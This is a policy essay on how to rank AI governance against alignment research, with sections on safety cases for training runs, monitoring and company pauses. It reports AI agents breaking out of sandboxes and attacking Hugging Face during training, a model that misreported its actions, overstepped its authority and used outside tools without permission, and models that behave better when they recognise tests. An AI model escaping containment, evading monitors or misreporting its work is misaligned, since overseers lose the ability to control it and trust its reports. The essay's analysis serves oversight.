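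Rules and research can substitute for each other, as with limits on internet access during training. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has come to believe that developers should train frontier models without a live internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on such restrictions during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. If researchers could make models that reliably accepted a refusal, OpenAI could loosen the restriction. Substitution also works in the other direction. If governments stopped companies from racing one another, researchers could use slower and more expensive safety methods.

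Licences and tests make each other more effective, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 1,000 candidate models, 100 are dangerous. A weak test catches 40% of the dangerous models, and a strong test catches 80%. Companies hold back half of the models that fail if there is no licensing law, while the regulator blocks all of them if there is one. The table shows how many dangerous models reach the public in each case.

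| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide | 80 | 60 |
| Regulator blocks every failure | 60 | 20 |

The strong test prevents 20 additional dangerous releases when companies can ignore the result, and 40 when they cannot. Together, the law and the strong test prevent 60, which is 20 more than the sum of what each prevents alone. The number of safe models the law blocks also depends on the research. If the test wrongly fails a tenth of them, the regulator blocks 90.

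### Tools that the rules take for granted

Legislators have often written duties that nobody yet knew how to carry out. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical methods then available. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No evaluation existed for a wide range of risks, and researchers were unsure how well the existing ones measured what they were meant to.

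The reporting duties had a similar gap, because governments had no way to check whether anyone was training a large model without reporting it. Software that detects training has since partly closed this gap.

Reuel and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement, such as approval before release, could burden research and protect the largest companies without making products safe. They want researchers to work on the missing tools and governments to hire more technical experts, who can decide what developers should disclose and evaluate what they disclose. Much of this work is technical research meant to make rules work, so it does not fit neatly on either side of the comparison.

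Audits show the limits of the available methods. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of frontier developers into four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

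The top two levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to fund the research needed to reach them. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A law requiring the fourth level today would mandate audits that nobody can perform. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, and their value will depend partly on what researchers develop before then. A company can also change a model within days of an audit, so the paper proposes that findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

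### Building a safety case for a training run

Licensing a training run would require evidence before the model is finished, and safety cases are the most developed proposal for organising that evidence. Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to both the development of AI systems, including training and fine-tuning, and their deployment.

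On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents reached the internet during training, OpenAI published guidelines for such cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

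The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, and not the later use of the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Northmere, the invented developer from earlier sections, would need to argue three things before it continued a run:

- The model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Northmere reviews its training tasks by hand and with AI agents, removes those that reward cheating, and penalises attempts to hack the test environment. It measures how often the model recognises a test and sets a level that blocks further progress. It also keeps the model's written reasoning hidden from the automatic graders, so that training does not teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning.
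- The model could do little harm if it tried. Partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox, the network around it and every service the model could reach, and engineers close the gaps they find.
- Staff would notice an attempt and stop it. A live monitor, tuned to miss as little as possible, alerts a person on call and can pause the run by itself. Records of what the agents did go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

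Under the guidelines, staff also imagine in advance how the run might fail and record any dissent. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the run, and the company lists the remaining risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also let the board and ordinary technical staff veto a run, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

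Three protections give much more safety than one if they fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model attempts an escape during a run, a 1% chance that containment fails and a 5% chance that the monitor misses the escape. The chance of an unnoticed escape is then the product of the three, or 1 in 20,000. But a model clever enough to get through the containment may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes that succeed, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000. A safety case therefore needs evidence on how the protections fail together, which is harder to collect than evidence on each one.

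Of the three claims, current tests best support the one about monitoring, because a company can plant known misconduct and count how much of it the monitor catches. However, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a catch rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. A company can find flaws in containment by attacking its own network, but it cannot show that none remain. The alignment claim has the least support, because models such as Astra so often recognise the tests. A limit on test recognition helps only if that recognition is visible in the model's reasoning or internal states.

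Mowshowitz thinks that following all the guidelines would not give a developer an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, because any list of dangers omits those nobody has thought of. He also wants companies to count a model's escape attempt as an incident even if the model fails or gives up. This would give researchers more data, because attempts are presumably more common than successes.

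If a law required safety cases now, a regulator could judge whether a company had tested its network and whether its automatic stop worked. The regulator could not yet judge with much confidence whether the model would behave well if it had a real chance to escape. It would therefore have to either refuse permission for many frontier runs or approve them on incomplete evidence.

### How a failed test held back GPT-6.1 Astra

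Alignment tests can already change a company's decision. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September after internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in comments quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more prone to overstepping its authority. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

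OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it did not lose its whole investment. If the faults came from post-training, as this plan suggests, the company can try again without another large pretraining run.

Failing a safety test is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than passing is that it is safe. Models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, so a model that behaves badly in one probably behaves at least as badly elsewhere. A model that behaves well may have done so only because it recognised the test. Researchers can therefore provide the evidence for a rule that blocks models with clear faults sooner than for a rule that certifies models as safe.

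The decision is weaker evidence of what a company would do when safety and profit conflict. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its actions is a bad product, and Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also had a model less than a month old to sell instead. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and that failed a test for some rare but catastrophic behaviour.

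### Access, and a reason to adopt safety methods

Outside researchers can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them in. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine four claims:

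- training did not reward the model for working covertly against its developers
- demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI's monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims closely match the parts of a safety case that are hardest to support, and Apollo will have training data and partly trained versions of models to test them with. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. A law could set a minimum level of access and stop a company from withdrawing it after an embarrassing report.

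Researchers also need developers to use what they find, and good safety methods cost money. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company that pays for this has higher costs than competitors that offer the same service without it. OpenAI says that it paused training at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. It argues that shared standards would remove this disadvantage for companies that take more precautions.

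An agreement among competitors to hold back models might break antitrust law. Mowshowitz points out that this problem disappears when companies act in response to a law or a lawsuit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, but it would be voluntary and could not bind companies that do not join.

OpenAI's proposal for shared standards depends on further research. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal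 code. Regulators could not enforce such a standard until researchers developed a measure that works across companies.

### What companies have done with their own delays

Companies have slowed some of their work without a legal requirement to do so. These delays are the closest thing to evidence of how developers would use the extra time if a rule slowed them down.

| Delay in 2026 | What stopped | Position in early December | Published sign of a safety gain |
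|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by July | Staff access to a long-running model | Over, with limited access restored | Safeguards caught more misconduct in a replay, but OpenAI gave no figure |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Over | Monitoring raised an earlier alert in a replay |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference with frontier models, for 11 days | Over since 1 October | OpenAI found and fixed flaws, but did not measure the remaining risk |
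| Anthropic, pretraining | The next model's pretraining, from November to January | Still in force | None yet |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Standing commitment | None yet |

The first delay began when OpenAI employees used a new long-running model and found failures that the company's existing tests had missed. During the pause, OpenAI built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It then reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were low in severity. This is a before-and-after comparison, but the company chose the cases and knew what had gone wrong in them.

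OpenAI spent its two-week pause in August securing its research systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, and expanding its monitoring. It kept the largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models and collected more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. When it later replayed the July attack, the expanded monitoring alerted staff more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had originally breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

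The September pause followed the escape during training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes how OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and reported that it had found no easy way for agents to escape undetected by its monitors.

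One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, so the exercise also benefited people outside the company. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has repaired all of these weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the repairs.

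These pauses produced mostly security engineering. A few weeks is enough time to repair a network and install a better monitor, but probably not enough to explain a change such as Astra's greater control over its written reasoning.

Anthropic's delay is longer and has a different cause. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment, a decision Anthropic says it made independently of any security incident. Anthropic also has a 14-day wait before its staff use a new model to develop the next one, which is much shorter than the statutory wait Amodei proposes. Michael Sellitto, who heads the company's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said that a waiting period would need some means of verification, Rediff reports. For now, outsiders have to take Anthropic's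 word that its staff observe the 14-day wait.

### How much research a pause buys

Each month of a pause adds less than a month of safety research. While training is paused, chips accumulate, methods improve and companies collect data. This build-up, called an overhang, lets developers progress faster once the pause ends. Safety researchers may also work more slowly if they cannot use the newest models.

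A simple, illustrative model combines the two effects. Let T be the number of months until somebody builds a model that present safety methods cannot handle. Without a pause, researchers have T months of work before that deadline. Now add a pause of d months, in which safety research continues at a share r of its normal speed. The overhang shortens the time needed after the pause by h × d months, so researchers get r × d months of work during the pause and T − h × d months afterwards. The gain over having no pause is:

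research gained = (r − h) × d

With r = 0.7 and h = 0.2, a twelve-month pause gains (0.7 − 0.2) × 12 = 6 months of research. If T is 24 months, researchers complete 8.4 months of work during the pause and 21.6 months afterwards, for a total of 30 instead of 24. The dangerous model arrives 9.6 months later than without the pause. If h is at least as large as r, the pause gains nothing, however long it lasts.

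| r | h | Research gained from a twelve-month pause | Pause needed to gain six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.4 months | 30 months |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 months | 30 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 months lost | No length is enough |

There appears to be no published measurement of r or h, but the growth rates from earlier sections allow a rough estimate of h. Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold. A normal year's progress is then worth a 15-fold increase in compute, and better methods account for log 3 / log 15, or 41%, of that growth. If a pause stops companies from acquiring more chips and from starting larger runs, but does not slow research on methods, h is about 0.4. If it also halves the rate at which methods improve, h is about 0.2.

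If companies also keep adding chips at the normal rate, and can use them all as soon as the pause ends, h is close to 1. With r at 0.7, a twelve-month pause would then lose 3.6 months of research. Higher estimates of how fast methods improve also raise h. Even at the lower MIRI rate of 16-fold a year, methods alone give an h of 0.63, and a twelve-month pause gains less than a month of research. A pause that limits only the size of training runs could therefore achieve very little, which supports treaty drafts that also restrict research on methods.

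Two effects could make the overhang smaller. Developers often need large runs to find out whether a new method works at scale, so a pause on those runs also slows research on methods. Companies might also order fewer chips if they did not know when they could next train on them. How much these effects matter would depend on whether investors expected the pause to last.

The value of r depends on what the pause forbids. Some safety work needs frontier models, since OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model only by using it. Other work can use small open models, as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did, although the agents themselves ran on a much more capable one. Both kinds of work can continue if a pause stops new training but leaves existing models running. OpenAI's September pause also stopped internal inference with its frontier models, which would have interrupted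 many safety experiments if it had lasted longer.

r can even exceed 1 if a company moves people and chips from capability work to safety, and the priority that OpenAI gave to safety jobs in August was a small step in that direction. But r would probably fall during a long pause, as researchers ran out of things to learn from the existing models. The first six months of a pause may therefore gain more than the next six.

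The model also counts every month of research equally, whereas Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the most advanced system. If researchers would have had better models to study during the months lost to the overhang, and each of those months is worth two ordinary ones, the gain becomes (r − 2h) × d. With r = 0.7 and h = 0.2, a twelve-month pause gains 3.6 months of research, and a six-month gain requires a 20-month pause.

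If one company pauses while an equally advanced rival continues, the deadline does not move. For the company that paused, this is the same as an h of 1, so it gains research time only if r is above 1, meaning it does more safety work during the pause than it would have done anyway. A pause that binds every leading developer can gain time at a lower r because it also delays the deadline.

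## How should researchers and funders rank the two?

A pause on large training runs would give researchers more time, but no government has imposed one. Anyone choosing between policy work and research therefore has to judge how likely strong rules are and how well research would do without them. Most disputes about the ranking arise from different answers to those two questions.

### The case for governance first

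In 2024 a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, made a brief case for governance in *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*. The poster argued that much alignment research also improves capabilities and so may bring dangerous systems closer, that outsiders have little access to the most advanced models, and that a company racing its rivals may ignore even a good safeguard found by an outsider. The poster wanted more people to campaign for a pause, a slowdown or a treaty.

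One supporter added that alignment had turned out to be harder than expected, and another commenter disputed this. The language models of the time generally followed instructions, could explain what a shutdown would mean and did not resist it, although people had earlier argued that an AI pursuing goals would protect itself. Others replied that those models could barely pursue goals at all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 plainly could pursue goals, but according to METR, they were trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked, which is different from trying to survive.

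The same commenter pointed out that the most useful kind of governance work depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is very hard, governance should mainly delay AI until researchers can be confident in it, but if alignment is easy, governance should mainly prevent misuse and war.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on technical alignment for years before it moved its whole strategy to communications and policy. Its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher have compared four possible futures and what would have to go right in each. They prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to stop AI development and then use it. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a forum post about their report, explains that this path depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. But a single condition, such as an agreement between the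 United States and China, may be harder to achieve than several technical advances together.

Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, thinks policy work has too few advocates relative to researchers. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts that began partly as a fundraiser for his organisation, he estimates that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. He counted staff on organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and found fewer than 60 full-time advocates in the United States. He considers most governance research too abstract to help in a political fight, and says that good policy ideas need advocates to spread them and get them made into law.

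The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, updates this argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). The essay estimates that the US has 3.6 researchers per advocate and recommends at least as many advocates as researchers. It also argues that companies do not use the safety practices they already know. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice in the industry would score 59%. The gap between those scores supports the case for enforcement, but 59% is still far below 100%, which suggests that there is a lot of research left to do.

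Advocates also compete with a powerful industry for officials' attention. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. CeSIA's head acknowledges a stake in the argument because the think tank does this kind of work.

Advocacy can fail in ways that research seldom does. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, worries that early action will lock in bad rules. CeSIA's head replies that this matters much less if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, and concedes that the real disagreement is over the size of the danger, which Ball thinks is lower. Organisations known for advocacy may also lose invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings. A field with many organisations can partly solve this if some campaign publicly while others advise officials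 in private.

### The case for technical work first

People who put technical work first often agree that governments are moving slowly, but they see this as a reason to prioritize technical work. They argue that if strong rules are unlikely to arrive in time, companies will build advanced systems under roughly today's conditions, and somebody has to make those systems as safe as possible. Nobody has shown that making them safe on a short schedule is impossible.

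Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a plan in which the developer audits a system several times while building it, using many methods in parallel. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, engineers look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why the problem is so hard.

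This plan needs audits that miss few faults, though it does not need a theory of alignment. Suppose that 30% of training attempts produce a good model, 40% produce a faulty model that the audit catches, and 30% produce a faulty model that it misses. If the developer retrains until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being faulty, even though the audit catches more than half of faulty models. The risk is higher with models that recognise tests.

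David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher who complained of a bias towards technical work, raises a different objection, that partial progress on alignment can increase the danger. He calls this a "ditch of danger" in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. A badly aligned system is not useful, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes very useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the company has a strong incentive to deploy it anyway.

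Krueger also calls safety a common good, which companies lack the incentive to provide. He imagines a system that earns a company $1 billion but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, but the company keeps all of the money and bears almost none of the risk. Alignment would not remove the incentive to take such risks. It also would not settle whom a system should obey. A system that obeys only its developer could give that developer extreme power, while one that obeys every user could let many people exploit weaknesses in society at once.

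### Work that serves both

Krueger would like more technical researchers to support governance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield gave an example of such work in November 2026, when they asked on the Redwood Research blog how a pacing rule should define "capabilities activities". They want to limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, perhaps through legislation. The definition may need both engineers, who know how training works, and lawyers, who can make it harder to evade in court.

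The same blog reviewed Google DeepMind's safety reports on two Gemini 4 models and argued that the reports do not show that the risk of loss of control is low. Such reviews require technical skill, but regulators and journalists can use them without further research. CeSIA's head also supports research that demonstrates misbehaviour to policymakers, and a shared library of safety techniques that any developer could install. The library would make it harder for developers to use the excuse that safety is too expensive.

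Others prefer not to rank the two. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023), Holden Karnofsky recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security, and expects all of them to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Pursuing all four makes sense for a whole field, but it does not settle which job one person should take or how a funder should divide a budget.

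### How political will changes the right work

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed that the best technical plan depends on how seriously the world takes the danger. He calls the possibilities Plans A, B, C and D:

- Under Plan A, governments make a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI development.
- Under Plan B, there is no such agreement, but a government is willing to use its own power to gain time.
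- Under Plan C, a responsible company leads its competitors by between 1 and 12 months and will give up some of that lead for safety.
- Under Plan D, perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place, with little support. Greenblatt regards this as roughly the present situation.

Researchers with years to work can try to understand deeply how models think. Under Plan D, ten people with little authority should concentrate on measures that need few resources and that their employer will accept. For Plan C, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends that the leading company keep increasing capability until its AI systems can do safety research themselves, then pause. The company would use most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy enough to take over that research. Even so, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, because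 a lead of a few months is so short.

According to CeSIA's head, Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which reduces the estimated benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A by about a third. These figures are one researcher's judgements.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, details Plan A, a scenario it recommends but does not predict, in which action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan depends on an agreement between the two countries by 2029. One critic wants to stop researchers from sharing new algorithms, because an efficient enough one could make a superhuman system possible on modest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replies that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge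 the risks. Another critic would restrict the supply of compute but not algorithmic research, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The project also describes a stricter Plan S, which Kokotajlo says might be better than Plan A.

CeSIA's head objects that Greenblatt treats political will as fixed, whereas advocates are trying to change it. A researcher who prepares for Plan D may judge today's political will correctly and still underrate the value of making Plan C or Plan A more likely.

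### How many people work on each

The newest headcount, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the figures were 300 and 100, so the number doing technical work doubled while the number doing the other work grew fivefold. McAleese listed organisations that focus on the safety of very capable AI or contribute significantly to it, then estimated how many people at each did this work. A reader replied that dozens of organisations were missing, so both 2025 figures are probably too low, and they are also more than a year old.

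Spending is harder to compare because many technical researchers work at companies that do not usually publish separate safety budgets. A rough estimate, which assumes each worker costs $200,000 a year, puts the two fields' combined staff spending at about $220 million a year, or roughly the price of one training run of 10^26 FLOP. Technical research also needs chips, so its share of the money is probably larger than its share of the people.

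The value of an additional worker depends on how much a field can achieve as well as on how many people already work in it, so the smaller field is not always the better choice. Suppose the risk that a field removes is k × ln(n), where n is the number of workers and k measures how much the field can achieve. The next worker then removes about k/n. With 500 people in one field and 600 in the other, an additional worker in the smaller field removes 20% more risk if k is the same for both. If k is 20% larger in the bigger field, the advantage disappears. Similarly, Green-Lowe's ratio, in which one more advocate is worth three more policy researchers, holds only if advocacy and research can achieve equally much.

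A field may be small because it offers few useful jobs or because its opponents usually win. The formula also assumes that each worker adds a little progress, which fits politics badly because a bill either passes or fails.

Headcounts also leave out people who affect AI policy without working for a safety organisation, such as congressional staff, trade unionists and local campaigners. CeSIA's head compares about 45 non-technical AI safety organisations with 3,907 groups accredited as observers to the UN climate convention, and concludes that the field is badly neglected. But Krueger notes that climate scientists have agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years, and he is unimpressed by the results. Thousands of climate organisations were not enough, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of what one more AI advocate would achieve.

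### A simple model of the choice

An illustrative model makes the disagreement easier to locate. Let g be the chance that effective rules are in force in time. Let a be the chance that research suffices to avoid a catastrophe with those rules, and b the chance that it suffices without them. Then:

success = g × a + (1 − g) × b

With the invented values g = 0.2, a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, success is 0.14 + 0.32 = 0.46. Raising g by one percentage point adds a − b, or 0.3 points, while raising both a and b by one point adds 1 point. If b is only 0.1, success falls to 0.22, and raising g by one point adds 0.6 points.

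| Assumptions | a | b | Gain from one more point of g | Points of g that equal one point of both a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Research rarely suffices without rules | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Greenblatt's first figures | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Greenblatt's revised figures | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Research usually suffices anyway | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 10 |
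| Research rarely suffices even with rules | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |

The rows for Greenblatt treat Plan A as the case with effective rules and Plan D as the case without them.

In every row, a point of research is worth more than a point of g. On these assumptions, someone who puts governance first therefore needs to believe that g is 1.7 to 10 times easier to move. A low b usually helps the case for governance because it makes each point of g more valuable, and if b is low because alignment is hard, researchers will also struggle to raise it.

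The last row shows an exception. Pessimists about research should favour rules only if the rules can do more than buy a few extra months. MIRI's position makes sense because a long halt could prevent a catastrophe even if alignment remained unsolved, which would make *a* much higher than 0.2.

"Research suffices" means that researchers find adequate methods, companies use them and nobody then abuses the obedient systems. Suppose the chances of these are 80%, 70% and 70%. Without rules, b is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.39. Raising the chance of finding adequate methods from 80% to 90% raises b by about 5 points, half of what the researchers might expect. The 2024 forum poster's complaint about companies that ignore safeguards is reflected in the chance that companies use the methods.

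The model also helps in choosing between research projects. With g at 0.2, a method that is useful only if developers have plenty of time raises only a, and each point of a adds 0.2 points of success. A method that a hurried company will adopt can raise b, and each point of b adds 0.8. If g rose to 0.6, the slow method would become the better investment. Greenblatt's plans lead to the same conclusion.

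### How far politics can move now

The chance of effective American rules rose in November 2026. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat supported a bill, four Republican senators would be enough to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to stop. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

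After the election, Trump told reporters "I have the power of the veto", according to Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. He also said he did not want to spend two years "vetoing everything", according to AP's *Democratic sweep of Congress ushers in a new era*. Neither remark was specifically about AI, but the second suggests a deal may be possible.

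US public opinion favours AI safety rules. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep such rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

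That exit poll is weaker evidence of support for frontier rules than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which often worry people because of their effects on electricity and the environment. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes measures to protect electricity customers from data-centre costs. That is enough senators to override a veto, but a senator who wants to keep power bills down may have no opinion on training runs. Wiblin himself thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth most important reason for the result. Reuters and AP put more weight on the war with Iran and the cost of living.

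Wiblin describes four ways for Congress to act despite the veto:

- Pass measures that both parties already support. Requiring companies to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights and tightening chip exports probably have bipartisan majorities. Whistleblower protection, incident reporting and shutdown powers might have enough support too.
- Put provisions into bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. He would start with proper funding for CAISI, which would probably enforce any federal AI rules.
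- Use Senate confirmation hearings to question nominees for jobs that affect AI, and delay or reject unsuitable ones.
- Make company staff answer questions under oath about incidents, current training runs and unpublished safety tests.

Wiblin considers the confirmation hearings the least important of these and sees the power to demand information as a large opportunity. More than two dozen House members from both parties have already joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

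None of this would slow training much. Suppose g = 0.2 is the product of a 50% chance that a serious law passes, a 50% chance that it is strong enough and an 80% chance that officials enforce it. Better funding for CAISI might raise the chance of enforcement to 90%, which would raise g to 0.225. Sworn testimony might produce a stronger law. But Wiblin thinks Congress lacks a supermajority for rules that give companies enough extra time, and he expects that only another shocking incident would create that supermajority or change the president's mind.

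He compares such an incident with the Hugging Face attack and with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. In Wiblin's view, these did more than any other events to build support in Congress. In an essay published before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, CeSIA's head was sceptical of relying on such warnings. After an earlier experiment showed that a model could pretend to be aligned, experts soon began arguing about whether that was the warning they had expected. The effect Wiblin describes suggests that a concrete incident can move politics more than CeSIA's head expected.

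The two still agree that people must prepare before a severe event. Wiblin expects that willingness to act will grow 10-fold or even 100-fold after one. The legislators who then join the debate will know less about AI, and the public may want to punish companies. Having a carefully drafted bill ready would be very valuable in those weeks, because there would be little time to write one.

The states may act sooner than Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Wiblin wants California to act immediately as a stopgap. Delay is harmful because the training runs that a federal law would have to cover will keep growing while Congress debates it. Analysts expect companies to keep spending heavily on AI in 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political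 landscape for AI*.

### How automation changes the value of research

Chen and colleagues' trial showed that AI agents can cheaply do safety research on problems with good benchmarks. A person who spends the year trying small variations on a training method may therefore produce little that agents could not produce sooner.

Human work on the remaining problems could become more valuable. If agents handle 80% of the hours in a project, one researcher can supervise five projects in the time one used to take. The researcher then does what agents do badly, such as choosing the question, designing a test that a model cannot recognise as a test, or noticing that a result is wrong.

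CeSIA's head argues that automation strengthens the case for advocacy, because AI can speed up research but not agreement between people. AI agents can draft bills and summarise evidence, but senators still have to trust the people they hear from, and governments still have to agree to treaties. This argument is fairly strong for work that depends on personal relationships and weaker for policy papers, which agents can help write.

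Timing can favor either regulation or safety research. Research that AI agents will do better in two years can perhaps wait, while a law may need 18 months to take effect after it passes. But Wiblin cites a new METR report among the evidence that AI research could be fully automated as early as 2027. If progress then speeds up sharply, researchers will need their tests and monitoring in place beforehand. The human work most worth doing now is therefore the work that automated researchers will later depend on.

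### A machine-learning researcher inside a frontier company

For this person, technical safety work should usually come first. She can study unreleased models and change how the company trains them, so she can raise b directly, which most outsiders cannot do. She should start with known measures her employer has not yet adopted, since SaferAI's scores suggest there are many. After that, she could work on tests for faults that models may hide.

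A safety researcher at an AI company should keep a record of safety warnings that managers dismiss. CeSIA's head suggests that employees sign statements, press for stronger commitments and object openly when a company weakens one. Employees can influence public policy in ways that outside advocates cannot, as Coxon's resignation showed. But resigning also removes a safety researcher from the company, and later public resignations will probably attract less attention than the first.

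Her ranking should change if managers repeatedly override failed tests or if most of her work makes the product more capable. She should then move to another employer or to policy. Her ranking should also change if Congress starts calling witnesses, because an hour of accurate testimony might do more than a month of experiments. She would have a stronger reason to stay if her company gave safety staff the power to stop a training run.

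### A machine-learning researcher outside the companies

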